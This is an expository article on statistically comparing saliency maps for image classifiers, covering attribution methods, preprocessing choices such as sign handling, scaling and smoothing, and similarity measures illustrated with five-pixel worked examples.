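# Comparing saliency maps statistically: similarity measures, contour lines and significance tests

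## What an attribution map is and what comparing two of them can mean

An attribution map, or saliency map, is an array that gives each pixel of an input image a number for its importance to a model's output. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that scores a picture for each class on a fixed list, such as "tiger cat" or "fireboat". Researchers normally overlay the map on the picture as a heatmap, and viewers take the bright areas to be the parts the classifier relied on. Attribution maps are among the most common tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to find out why models give the outputs they do.

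People who use attribution maps often want to know whether two of them agree. A developer may have two maps of the same X-ray from different methods, or from before and after retraining a model. Two maps can be similar in some respects but not others, and what their similarity means depends on where they came from.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) formally defined attribution in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Let F be a function that turns an image x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into a score between 0 and 1, and let x′ be a baseline, an image that represents the absence of content (for object recognition they use a black one). An attribution relative to x′ is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the score F(x). The definition doesn't specify how to calculate a contribution, and researchers have proposed dozens of methods for doing so. Sarpong and Commey (2026)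 survey the mathematics behind these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. The choice of baseline is one such assumption, and a different baseline can give a different map.

### Three ways of making a map

The gradient map is the simplest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the derivative of one class's score with respect to every value in the image. Each derivative measures how fast the score would change if that value changed slightly. A colour pixel has red, green and blue values, and so three derivatives. Simonyan et al. used the largest absolute value of the three as the pixel's importance. The resulting map is unsigned, so it doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. It has the full resolution of the image and, according to the textbook *Introduction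 to Computer Vision* (2026), tends to be noisy.

A derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of the image, and there the score may have stopped moving. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. This f climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, although the step from a baseline of 0 to x = 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, goes in a straight line from the baseline image to the real one and averages the gradients on the way. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel's value in the image and in the baseline:

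IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the change in the input, 2, gives 1, the whole change in the output. For images too, the values of the map add up to F(x) − F(x′). An integrated-gradients map has the full resolution of the image, and its values are positive for pixels that raised the score from the baseline and negative for pixels that lowered it.

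Grad-CAM works on an inner layer of the network instead. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which records how strongly some visual pattern is present at each place. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the last layer of feature maps and averages it over each map to get that map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to 0, to keep only the evidence in favour of the class. Like the gradient map, the result has no negative values, but Grad-CAM removes negative influence, whereas the gradient map counts it as importance.

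Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues give a 14×14 grid for VGG and AlexNet, two older networks, and *JAFAR* (2025), a paper on sharpening feature maps, starts from the same grid size for a vision transformer and a 224×224 image. A network that halves the width and height of such an image five times ends with a 7×7 grid, which is a common size. Software then interpolates the grid to the size of the image, so all 50,176 values in a map made from a 7×7 grid come from 49 numbers.

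### Two meanings of "saliency map"

People who study eye movements use the term "saliency map" differently, to mean a prediction of where people look in a picture. They test the prediction against a fixation map, which they make by recording the points where viewers' eyes rest and blurring each point over its surroundings. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) proposes defining a saliency model, in this sense, as a probability density over possible fixations, a definition that involves no classifier. Researchers can check a gaze prediction with an eye tracker, but they can't check an attribution map in the same way because no instrument records a pixel's true importance to a network.

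Both objects have one number per pixel, which is why explanation research took many measures from eye-tracking research. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) analysed eight of these measures and found that they rank the same saliency models inconsistently. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023), Amorim, Abreu and colleagues adapted ten such measures to attribution maps. They trained classifiers to detect tumours in small images of lymph-node tissue and made maps with eight methods. They then scored each map against one from ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing its parts with learned prototypes and produces a map as it does so. The maps closest to ProtoPNet's overall came from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image, and occlusion, which covers one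 part of the image at a time and records the drop in the classifier's score.

Amorim and colleagues treat the ProtoPNet map as the ground truth. That is a large assumption, since the map comes from a network trained separately from the one being explained, even if the two share a base architecture. The ProtoPNet maps were also smooth and low in resolution, so a method may have scored well because its maps had a similar texture. The paper names smoothness as a possible reason for the ranking.

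### Agreement and correctness

An explanation is usually called "faithful" if its claim about the model is correct, which is how *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the term. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, requires a faithful map to mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others.

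Two maps can agree closely and both fail that test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the output of several attribution methods with that of an edge detector, a filter that marks the outlines in a picture without using a classifier. Some of the maps looked very much like the edge image, especially those from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values as they pass back through the network. The resemblance comes from the picture, which both the filter and the method take as input, so it is not evidence about the classifier.

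A test of faithfulness therefore has to involve the model. One common test alters the pixels that the map ranks highest and records how far the model's score falls. The result is hard to interpret because the altered picture may be unlike any training image, which could be enough to lower the score. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of altered data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method.

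### Four comparisons

Comparisons of maps differ in what stays fixed and what changes, and the same score means something different in each case.

The most familiar comparison is between maps from two methods applied to one model and one image. High agreement shows that the highlighted regions do not depend on which of the two methods is used. This offers some reassurance if the methods calculate importance differently, but very little if they do not. Adebayo and colleagues mention a proof that, for ReLU networks without bias terms and with a baseline of zero, two well-known methods (ε-LRP and one form of DeepLIFT) are equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. Maps that agree for this reason are not independent evidence.

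Low agreement between two maps shows that a conclusion drawn from one of them depends on the method, but not that either method is wrong. For example, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, gives each input ½. Both sets of credits add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either method is "somewhat subjective". Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5,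 where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation.

Another kind of comparison keeps the method and the image fixed and changes the model. The two models may be training runs that differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights, among other things), different architectures, or one network at two stages of training. High agreement means that the difference between the models has little effect on the map. If the models differ only in their seed, this is evidence that the explanation is stable. High agreement between a trained network and a copy with random weights counts against the method, because a map that stays the same when everything the network has learned is removed cannot explain what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues built a test on this reasoning.

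Low agreement between two models' maps may mean that the models rely on different parts of the image, or that the method magnifies differences that do not matter. Gradients and integrated gradients reduce the second risk somewhat, because they give identical maps for any two networks that return the same output for every possible image. LRP and DeepLIFT lack this property, which Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. Grad-CAM does not guarantee it either, because two networks with the same outputs can have different inner layers.

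In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) show how much the result of a comparison can depend on the attribution method. They trained three networks on chest X-rays and compared each network's maps from epoch 8, when most of the network was still frozen, with its maps from epoch 19, after fine-tuning. They kept only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs. Their main score was IoU, the area two highlighted regions share divided by the area they cover together.

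With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3's maps changed least (0.78, against 0.70 for DenseNet201 and 0.52 for ResNet50V2). With Grad-CAM++, another relative, DenseNet201's maps changed least (0.69, against 0.64 for InceptionV3). Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, which is too strong, since ResNet50V2 came last with both methods. The spread between images was also larger than the gap between the top two networks, although Elangovan and Ting report all the differences between networks as statistically significant. Still, the choice of method determined which of those two networks looked steadier.

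A researcher can also compare an attribution map with human data, either a fixation map or an object mask, which marks the pixels of an object that a person has outlined. High agreement shows that the map is plausible, meaning that it highlights what a person would look at or point to. It does not show that the model relied on those pixels. A map that is always bright in the middle would also agree well on photographs with the object in the centre. Low agreement may mean that the map is poor or that the model relies on the object's surroundings. For example, in a picture of a cabbage butterfly from Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients also highlights pixels on the leaf, which may well have contributed to the model's score.

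Researchers nonetheless use object annotations to rate methods. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and compared it with the true box around the object. Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5% and the gradient map 61.1%. Both figures include the 30.4% of images for which the network's top class was wrong, because the contest rules count those as errors wherever the box lies. The scores therefore depend on both the network and the map. So do the results of a benchmark by Saporta and colleagues, cited by Elangovan and Ting, in which all seven attribution methods located findings on chest X-rays less well than radiologists did. The networks may have relied on other parts of the X-rays, or the maps may have shown the wrong location for the parts they relied on.

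Maps of different images are the hardest to compare because their pixels don't correspond. The same position may hold a beak in one photograph and sky in the next. High agreement means that importance lies in the same part of the frame, perhaps because the objects are in the same place or because the method produces much the same map for every image. We can learn almost nothing from low agreement, since we would expect it for two unrelated photographs. The comparison is more useful when the images line up, as portraits or chest X-rays roughly do. It can also serve as a baseline, since two maps of one image should agree better than maps of two unrelated images.

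### A five-pixel example

Real maps have tens of thousands of values, too many to check a measure by hand. Four short strips are enough to show how the measures differ. Each strip is the attribution map of an imaginary picture one pixel high and five pixels wide.

| Strip | Pixel values | Relation to A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | the starting map |
| B | 0, 6, 3, 1, 0 | A moved one pixel to the right |
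| C | 0, 0, 1, 3, 6 | A mirrored |
| D | 36, 9, 1, 0, 0 | A with every value squared |

B has the same peak and adjacent slope as A, but one pixel further along, as might happen when two methods highlight the same object and place it slightly differently. C contains the same five numbers as A but has its peak at the opposite end. D ranks the pixels in the same order as A but concentrates the importance more, with 78% of the total in the first pixel compared with 60% in A. Which of the six possible pairs is the most alike?

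## Preparing the maps: sign, scale, resolution and smoothing

How similar two saliency maps appear depends on both the measure and how a researcher prepares the values. The five-pixel strips need little preparation because they have the same length and no negative values. Real maps may differ in sign, colour channels, resolution and scale, and most steps that remove these differences also remove information.

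Two correlation coefficients are enough to show most of the effects. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the values of two maps follow a straight-line relation. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on the ranks of the values.

### Sign

The signed strips (2, −2, 1, −1, 0) and (−2, 2, −1, 1, 0) have Pearson and Spearman correlations of −1, because wherever one has evidence for the class, the other has equally strong evidence against it. Taking absolute values turns both strips into (2, 2, 1, 1, 0), and both correlations become +1. Setting negative values to 0 instead gives (2, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1, 0), which have a Pearson correlation of −0.56.

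A published dispute depended on whether the maps kept their signs. In a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported that networks with random weights produce maps much like those of trained networks. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) repeated the comparison for integrated gradients on 50 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The Spearman correlation between the trained and random networks' maps was high when they used absolute values but fell to 0 when they kept the signs.

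Sundararajan and Taly found that the black background also raises the correlation between maps. Integrated gradients gives 0 to every pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, these pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image, whatever the network. After taking absolute values, they tie for the lowest rank in both maps. Suppose a share z of the pixels is 0 in both maps and the remaining values are positive and unrelated. For a large map, the Spearman correlation is then about 3z/(1 + z + z²), which is 0.86 for z = 0.5 and 0.98 for z = 0.8. Sundararajan and Taly's simulation agrees with this, giving a correlation above 0.8 when half the pixels were shared zeros.

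When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between the absolute maps dropped to about 0.4. They attribute the remaining correlation to the formula for integrated gradients, which multiplies each average gradient by the change in the pixel's value. That change is the same for both networks. When they multiplied the images by pairs of unrelated random vectors, the correlation was 0.42.

Sundararajan and Taly are two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, and they tested only digits. But Adebayo and colleagues later computed the correlation with and without signs for a larger network on photographs, and the signed correlation again went to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

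Taking absolute values is sometimes appropriate. In a gradient map, the sign shows whether brightening a pixel would raise the score, so a dark bird on a pale sky and a pale bird on a dark sky could produce opposite signs at equally important pixels. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) similarly takes absolute values because the size of an attribution matters in its regression tasks but the direction does not.

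Handling sign is harder when the maps come from different kinds of methods. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes the absolute value of every map because gradient methods produce signed values and relatives of Grad-CAM produce positive ones. The values are then in the same range but still mean different things, because the absolute value of an integrated-gradients map counts evidence against the class as importance, whereas Grad-CAM has already dropped such evidence. Setting the negative integrated-gradients values to 0 would match Grad-CAM more closely.

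Setting negative values to 0 is also common in comparisons with human gaze, since a fixation map has none. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, do this and state that they are testing only the part of the explanation that supports the class. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) does the same, partly because versions that kept the negative values performed worse. A researcher who chooses the best-scoring of several preparations has to confirm its score on other images, because part of the original score will be luck.

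Taking absolute values does not always raise agreement. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) tried three kinds of post-processing on attributions for heart recordings. For attributions carried over from the standard 12-lead recording to a 3D reconstruction, taking absolute values lowered the rank correlation to −0.07.

### Colour channels

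A gradient or integrated-gradients map of a colour picture has three numbers per pixel, and most measures need one. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, mention the average and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) as alternatives.

For a pixel with channel values (3, −3, 0), the average is 0, the largest absolute value is 3 and the L2 norm is 4.2. The average keeps the sign but lets positive and negative values cancel. The other two rules prevent this cancellation but lose the sign, and they can also rank pixels differently. A pixel with values (3, 3, 3) ranks above one with (4, 0, 0) by the L2 norm but below it by the largest absolute value. The choice of rule can therefore alter every measure, including those based on ranks.

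For integrated gradients, adding the channels keeps the map's total equal to the change in the model's score. The order of the steps also matters, because taking absolute values before averaging gives the pixel (3, −3, 0) a value of 2 instead of 0.

### Resolution

Most measures compare two maps pixel by pixel, so both must have the same width and height. Stefani and colleagues enlarge their 14×14 Grad-CAM maps to 448×448 with bilinear interpolation, so each new value is a weighted average of at most four neighbouring grid values.

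Repeating every pixel of strips A and B once adds no information. A becomes (6, 6, 3, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and B changes in the same way. The Pearson correlation between the strips and the IoU of their highlighted regions stay exactly the same. But a significance test that treats pixels as independent would now use ten observations instead of five, so the same correlation could become significant merely because the picture was enlarged.

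Alternatively, we can shrink the finer map, for example by averaging a 224×224 map over blocks of 32×32 pixels to match a 7×7 grid. This discards the fine map's detail, but the coarse map has nothing to compare that detail with. If we enlarge the coarse map instead, the missing detail counts as disagreement, so a low score may reflect the difference in resolution rather than in the regions the methods highlight.

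Shrinking a signed map can cancel evidence within a block. Two neighbouring pixels with values 4 and −2 average to 1. They average to 2 if we first set negatives to 0, and to 3 if we first take absolute values.

### Smoothing

Smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Fixation maps are smooth by construction, while gradient maps are noisy, so researchers often blur the attribution map before comparing them. This removes fine detail and exact position. This loss is sometimes intended. For example, *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* smooths its maps to reduce the penalty for importance that falls just outside the correct brain region.

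In the five-pixel example, we can replace each pixel by the average of itself and its immediate neighbours. (The end pixels have only one neighbour.)

| Strip | Before smoothing | After smoothing | Pearson correlation with A, before | Pearson correlation with A, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 4.5, 3.3, 1.3, 0.3, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 3, 3, 3.3, 1.3, 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
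| C | 0, 0, 1, 3, 6 | 0, 0.3, 1.3, 3.3, 4.5 | −0.73 | −0.92 |

Maps A and B have their peaks one pixel apart. They are almost uncorrelated before smoothing and strongly correlated after a light blur. Maps A and C have their peaks at opposite ends, and smoothing makes them less similar. Smoothing therefore raises the similarity of maps that share a broad pattern but differ in detail.

Smoothing also raises the correlation between maps by reducing noise. Suppose two maps share a pattern with variance 1, and each adds its own independent noise with variance 3. Their correlation is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If smoothing averages ten pixels at a time and the pattern is broad enough to keep its variance, the noise variance falls to 0.3 and the correlation rises to 1/1.3 = 0.77.

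In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) measured a related effect. They used SSIM, an index of structural similarity between images, to compare maps from trained networks with maps from partly or fully randomised copies. They then repeated the comparison after averaging each map over 50 noisy versions of the input, which removes noise from the map without blurring it across pixels.

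Similarity rose strongly for gradient-based methods and barely changed for others, such as guided backpropagation. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Differences in noise therefore explain part of the apparent difference between methods, but most of the gap remained. Hedström and colleagues also caution that noisiness is arguably a property of the method, and that users will see the noisy map.

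In a brain-imaging study, *A numerical variability approach to results stability tests* (2023), the test of whether two results agree became more permissive as the smoothing kernel widened, but it could still distinguish different people's brains with a wide kernel. The usable settings differed from person to person, so no single width suited all the data.

### Extreme values

One very large value can dominate a map. Min-max scaling subtracts a map's smallest value and divides by the range, so the values run from 0 to 1. Strip A becomes (1, 0.5, 0.17, 0, 0). If the first pixel were 60 instead of 6, the result would be (1, 0.05, 0.02, 0, 0). The second pixel's attribution is unchanged, but its scaled value is a tenth of what it was. At a level of 0.5, that pixel drops out of the highlighted region, and the IoU between the two versions of the map is ½. Their Pearson correlation is 0.90, and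 their Spearman correlation is 1.

The usual remedy for outliers is to cap the map's values. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* scales each map to its 99th percentile, the value that 99% of the map's values don't exceed, and cuts off everything higher. On a 224×224 map, this gives the top 502 or so pixels the same value. The cap keeps a few outliers from distorting the rest of the map, but it also erases the order of the pixels that the method rated most important, so it is a poor choice for comparing peaks.

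### Scale

After these steps the maps' values may still differ by several orders of magnitude. Min-max scaling is common, but on a signed map it moves the zero point. The strip (2, −2, 1, −1, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0.75, 0.25, 0.5), so the last pixel, which contributed nothing, now counts as highlighted at a level of 0.5. Dividing by the largest absolute value keeps zero at zero. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses this division for most of its metrics and specifies that it is not min-max scaling.

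Both kinds of scaling depend on extreme values. Binder and colleagues object that the maximum is an unstable statistic, because for normally distributed values it keeps growing with the number of draws. The largest of 49 draws lies on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 50,176 draws about 4.2. They divide instead by the square root of the second moment, which is the average of the squared values:

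A′ᵢ = Aᵢ / √((A₁² + … + Aₙ²)/n)

Binder and colleagues choose the second moment over the standard deviation because it measures distance from zero, which stands for no contribution, rather than from the mean, which has no such meaning in an attribution map. Dividing by the root of the second moment is also less sensitive to outliers than dividing by the maximum. Suppose a map of 50,176 pixels has a second moment of 1 and a maximum of 5. If we divide by the maximum, raising one pixel to 100 shrinks every other scaled value to a twentieth of its previous size. If we divide by the root of the second moment, the other values fall by only about 9%. However, the scaled map has no fixed range, which makes it awkward to display. Binder and colleagues treat scaling for display and scaling for comparison as different goals.

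Distribution-based measures need non-negative values that sum to 1. Stefani and colleagues apply min-max scaling before they divide by the sum, which can change the result. The strip (7, 4, 2, 1, 1) is A with 1 added to every pixel. Dividing by the sum alone gives the first pixel 47% of the total. Applying min-max scaling first removes the added 1, so the first pixel gets 60%, as in A.

The right scale can also depend on the measure. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, compared attribution maps with regions that participants had drawn. They used min-max scaling for cosine similarity, and scaled each map to a sum of 1 before summing the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. Multiplying a map by a constant changes a sum of differences but not cosine similarity.

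All these methods normally scale each image separately, which hides differences between images. A map with tiny attributions and a map with huge ones both end up with a maximum of 1. Sundararajan and Taly found that the total of an integrated-gradients map approached 0 as they randomised the network. Min-max scaling hides this change. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) avoids the problem by dividing by the largest value across its 1,000 test images, but this lets one outlier in one image set the scale for the whole set.

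Converting values to ranks discards the most information. If 5 is the highest rank and tied pixels share the average of their ranks, A and D both become (5, 4, 3, 1.5, 1.5), which hides the fact that D is far more concentrated. Ranking also spreads out the many near-zero background pixels, so tiny differences there get as much weight as differences near the peak.

The table shows which measures can change when someone applies a step to one of two maps.

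| Step | Information lost | Pearson | Spearman | IoU at a fixed level | Distribution-based measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by a positive constant | overall size | same | same | can change | same |
| Min-max scaling | overall size, position of zero | same | same | can change | can change |
| Squaring a non-negative map | none | can change | same | can change | can change |
| Conversion to ranks | distances between values | can change | same | can change | can change |
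| Capping high values | order among the capped pixels | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| Setting negatives to 0 | all evidence against the class | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| Absolute values | sign | can change | can change | can change | can change |

The "same" entries follow from the definitions. Pearson correlation subtracts each map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels any added constant and any positive factor. Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the values, which a strictly increasing transformation doesn't change.

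IoU has neither protection. After min-max scaling, A is (1, 0.5, 0.17, 0, 0) and D is (1, 0.25, 0.03, 0, 0). At a level of 0.5, A's region has two pixels and D's has one, so the IoU is ½, although the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.96. If we cap D at 9 before scaling, its second pixel enters the region and the IoU rises to 1. A region defined as the top 40% of pixels is the same for both maps even without the cap.

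### Settings to report

Missing details can make a published score impossible to reproduce. Adebayo and colleagues write that they scaled their maps to the range −1 to 1. Binder and colleagues describe this scaling as division by the maximum absolute value, but Hedström and colleagues describe it as normalisation by the minimum and maximum.

These are different operations. For the values (4, −1, 0), division by the largest absolute value gives (1, −0.25, 0), while min-max scaling to the same range gives (1, −1, −0.6). Absolute values then turn the results into (1, 0.25, 0) and (1, 1, 0.6), which do not even rank the pixels in the same way. A reader can reproduce a score only if the report states:

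- whether the maps kept their signs, and if not, whether the researcher took absolute values or set negatives to 0;
- the rule for combining colour channels;
- the original resolution of each map, the resolution of the comparison and the interpolation method;
- the type and width of any smoothing, in pixels of the compared map;
- the percentile or value of any cap;
- the scaling formula, whether it used one image or the whole set, and what happened to maps with the same value everywhere, for which min-max scaling would divide by 0;
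- any pixels left out, such as those equal to the baseline;
- the order of all these steps.

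## Measures that compare maps pixel by pixel, by rank or by local structure

Many similarity measures compare each pixel or small patch of one map with the same position in the other. Let maps a and b have n pixels each, with values aᵢ and bᵢ. Some measures use these values directly, while others use only their order, the highest-ranked pixels or the local pattern. On the five-pixel strips, the map closest to A depends on the measure.

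### Mean squared error

The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between the maps:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

MSE is a distance, so identical maps have an MSE of 0. It has no upper limit unless the maps have a fixed range. Strips A and B differ by 6, −3, −2, −1 and 0, which gives an MSE of 50/5 = 10. The MSE is 18 for A and C and 187 for A and D. D peaks in the same place as A but has the highest MSE because its values are larger. If we first divide each strip by its sum, the MSE from A is 0.10 for B, 0.18 for C and 0.01 for D, so D becomes the closest to A.

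Even after scaling, MSE also favours maps with no pattern. The flat strip (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) has an MSE of 5.2 from A, about half of B's, even though B contains A's whole pattern shifted by one pixel.

An experiment in *The Generalizability of Explanations* (Tan, 2023) shows a similar effect. Tan trained a network to reproduce attribution maps of handwritten digits made with LIME, a method that randomly switches off parts of an image and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. With only ten random samples per image, LIME's maps are unreliable. The network's copies had a low mean absolute error (0.165), but their Pearson and Spearman correlations with the originals were only about 0.02. Tan notes that error measures like this are sensitive to extreme values and give pixels with little attribution the same weight as the rest.

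### Pearson correlation

Pearson correlation compares how the two maps vary around their own means, ā and b̄:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

The correlation is undefined if either map is flat. The mean of A is 2, so its deviations are (4, 1, −1, −2, −2). Those of B are (−2, 4, 1, −1, −2). The products of the paired deviations add up to 1, and the squared deviations of each strip add up to 26, so the correlation is 1/26, or 0.04. It is this low because B is shifted by one pixel from A. The correlation is −19/26, or −0.73, for A and C, and 0.96 for A and D.

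If we rescale both maps to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the MSE equals 2(1 − r). The MSE and r then rank pairs of maps by similarity in the same order, so there is little reason to report both.

The largest values influence Pearson correlation most. The first pixel contributes 71% of the sum of products for A and D. A few bright pixels can therefore produce a high score, even if the maps have little in common elsewhere.

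The measure also penalises missing importance equally, whichever map it is missing from. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* points out that the score therefore can't be used to tell which kind of error caused a difference. The distance between two peaks also has no effect on the score once they no longer overlap. The strip (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) has a correlation of −0.25 with both (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1).

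### Spearman correlation

Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks. If tied pixels again share their average rank, A has ranks (5, 4, 3, 1.5, 1.5) and B has ranks (1.5, 5, 4, 3, 1.5), so their correlation is 0.13. For A and C it is −0.95, and for A and D, which have the same ranks, it is 1.

Attribution maps often contain many zeros, so the treatment of ties matters. Textbooks give a shortcut formula, 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between a pixel's two ranks. It is exact only without ties, and for A and C it gives −0.85 instead of −0.95. Some code sorts the pixels and numbers them in sequence, which breaks ties by position. If the leftmost of the tied pixels gets the lowest rank, the correlation between A and B changes sign, to −0.10.

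Rank correlation can also hide agreement, because it gives weight to unimportant pixels. Suppose two large maps put the same pixels in the top 5%, in the same order, but rank the other 95% independently of each other. Their Spearman correlation is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14, even though a person who looks only at the highlighted areas would see perfect agreement.

### Top-k overlap

Top-k overlap ignores everything except the k highest-ranked pixels of each map. If T(a) and T(b) are these two sets, the overlap is:

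|T(a) ∩ T(b)| / k

The result ranges from 0 to 1. Papers also call the measure top-k intersection, top-k accuracy or feature agreement. With k = 2, A and B share one pixel (0.5), A and C share none (0), and A and D share both (1). IoU is lower for partly overlapping sets because it divides by the number of pixels in their union, so A and B have an IoU of ⅓.

The measure ignores order within the top set, and a pixel ranked just below the set counts the same as one at the bottom of the map. Ties can leave the set undefined. In A, for instance, two pixels with a value of 0 tie for fourth place, so the top-4 set depends on the sorting rule.

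The overlap expected by chance also depends on k. Two random sets of k pixels from a map of n pixels share a fraction k/n of their pixels on average. Tan used the top 25%, so the expected overlap is 0.25. For LIME with ten samples, the overlap between the copied and original maps was 0.26, about the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.45 with 30 samples, 0.51 with 50 and 0.64 with 100.

To compare overlaps for different k, we can subtract the expected value and rescale:

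(overlap − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

This gives 0 for chance-level overlap and 1 for identical sets. The top-2 overlap of 0.5 between A and B becomes 0.17, because two random pairs of pixels from a strip of five overlap by 0.4 on average. The correction accounts only for the average chance overlap. In smooth maps, neighbouring pixels tend to enter the top set together, so chance overlap varies widely from one pair of maps to the next.

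### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made early use of top-k overlap in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They tested whether a barely visible change to an image could alter its attribution map without altering the predicted class. They used 512 correctly classified photographs, the SqueezeNet network and three attribution methods: the gradient map, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

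No pixel value could change by more than a set limit, which was at most 8 on the usual 0–255 scale. The baseline moved every pixel value up or down at random by that limit. Other attacks altered the image in up to 300 small steps, each chosen to change the map. One reduced the importance of the original top-k pixels. Another moved the map's centre of mass, the average pixel position weighted by importance.

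With random changes of size 8, the original and new maps shared less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels on average, for all three methods. Chance overlap in a map of 224×224 pixels would be 2%, so the new maps kept much of the original ranking. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that the random changes did not substantially alter the maps' overall shape. A low top-k overlap can therefore come from local reshuffling that a viewer would hardly notice.

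The two attacks were far more effective than random changes and had similar effects on top-1,000 overlap and Spearman correlation, but the attack on the centre of mass changed the maps' appearance most. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the shift in the centre of mass matched the visible change better than the other two measures did. They support this with example maps, not viewers' ratings.

In the five-pixel example, the centre of mass is at position 1.5 for A, 2.5 for B, 4.5 for C and 1.2 for D. The centre therefore shifts by 1 pixel between A and B and by 3 pixels between A and C. A correlation doesn't express this shift in pixels. However, maps with quite different shapes can have the same centre. For example, the strips (5, 0, 0, 0, 5) and (0, 0, 10, 0, 0) are both centred on the third pixel.

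Ghorbani and colleagues don't attribute the changes to faults in the attribution methods. A gradient map describes the network's behaviour at one input, and both the original and the new map may describe it correctly. In this experiment, low similarity is mainly evidence that the network itself behaves differently at two nearly identical inputs.

### Rank and sign agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, based their measures on interviews with 25 data scientists at three US companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. All but one thought the importance values from different methods were not directly comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, usually the top five to ten, and at the features' order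 and signs.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into four top-k measures, each of which counts features and divides the count by k. A feature can be a pixel, a word or a column of tabular data. The top k features are those with the largest absolute values. The table shows scores for k = 2 and includes −A, the strip (−6, −3, −1, 0, 0).

| Measure | Features it counts | A and B | A and D | A and −A |
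|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | in both top-k sets | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | in both sets, with the same rank | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | in both sets, with the same sign | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | in both sets, with the same rank and sign | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rank agreement is very strict. A and B share a pixel that ranks second in A and first in B, so it doesn't count. If two maps have the same top 1,000 pixels in the same order, moving the last of them to first place in one map pushes all the others down one rank and reduces the agreement to 0. Krishna and colleagues also tried less strict variants, including one that gives partial credit for nearby ranks, and found slightly less disagreement.

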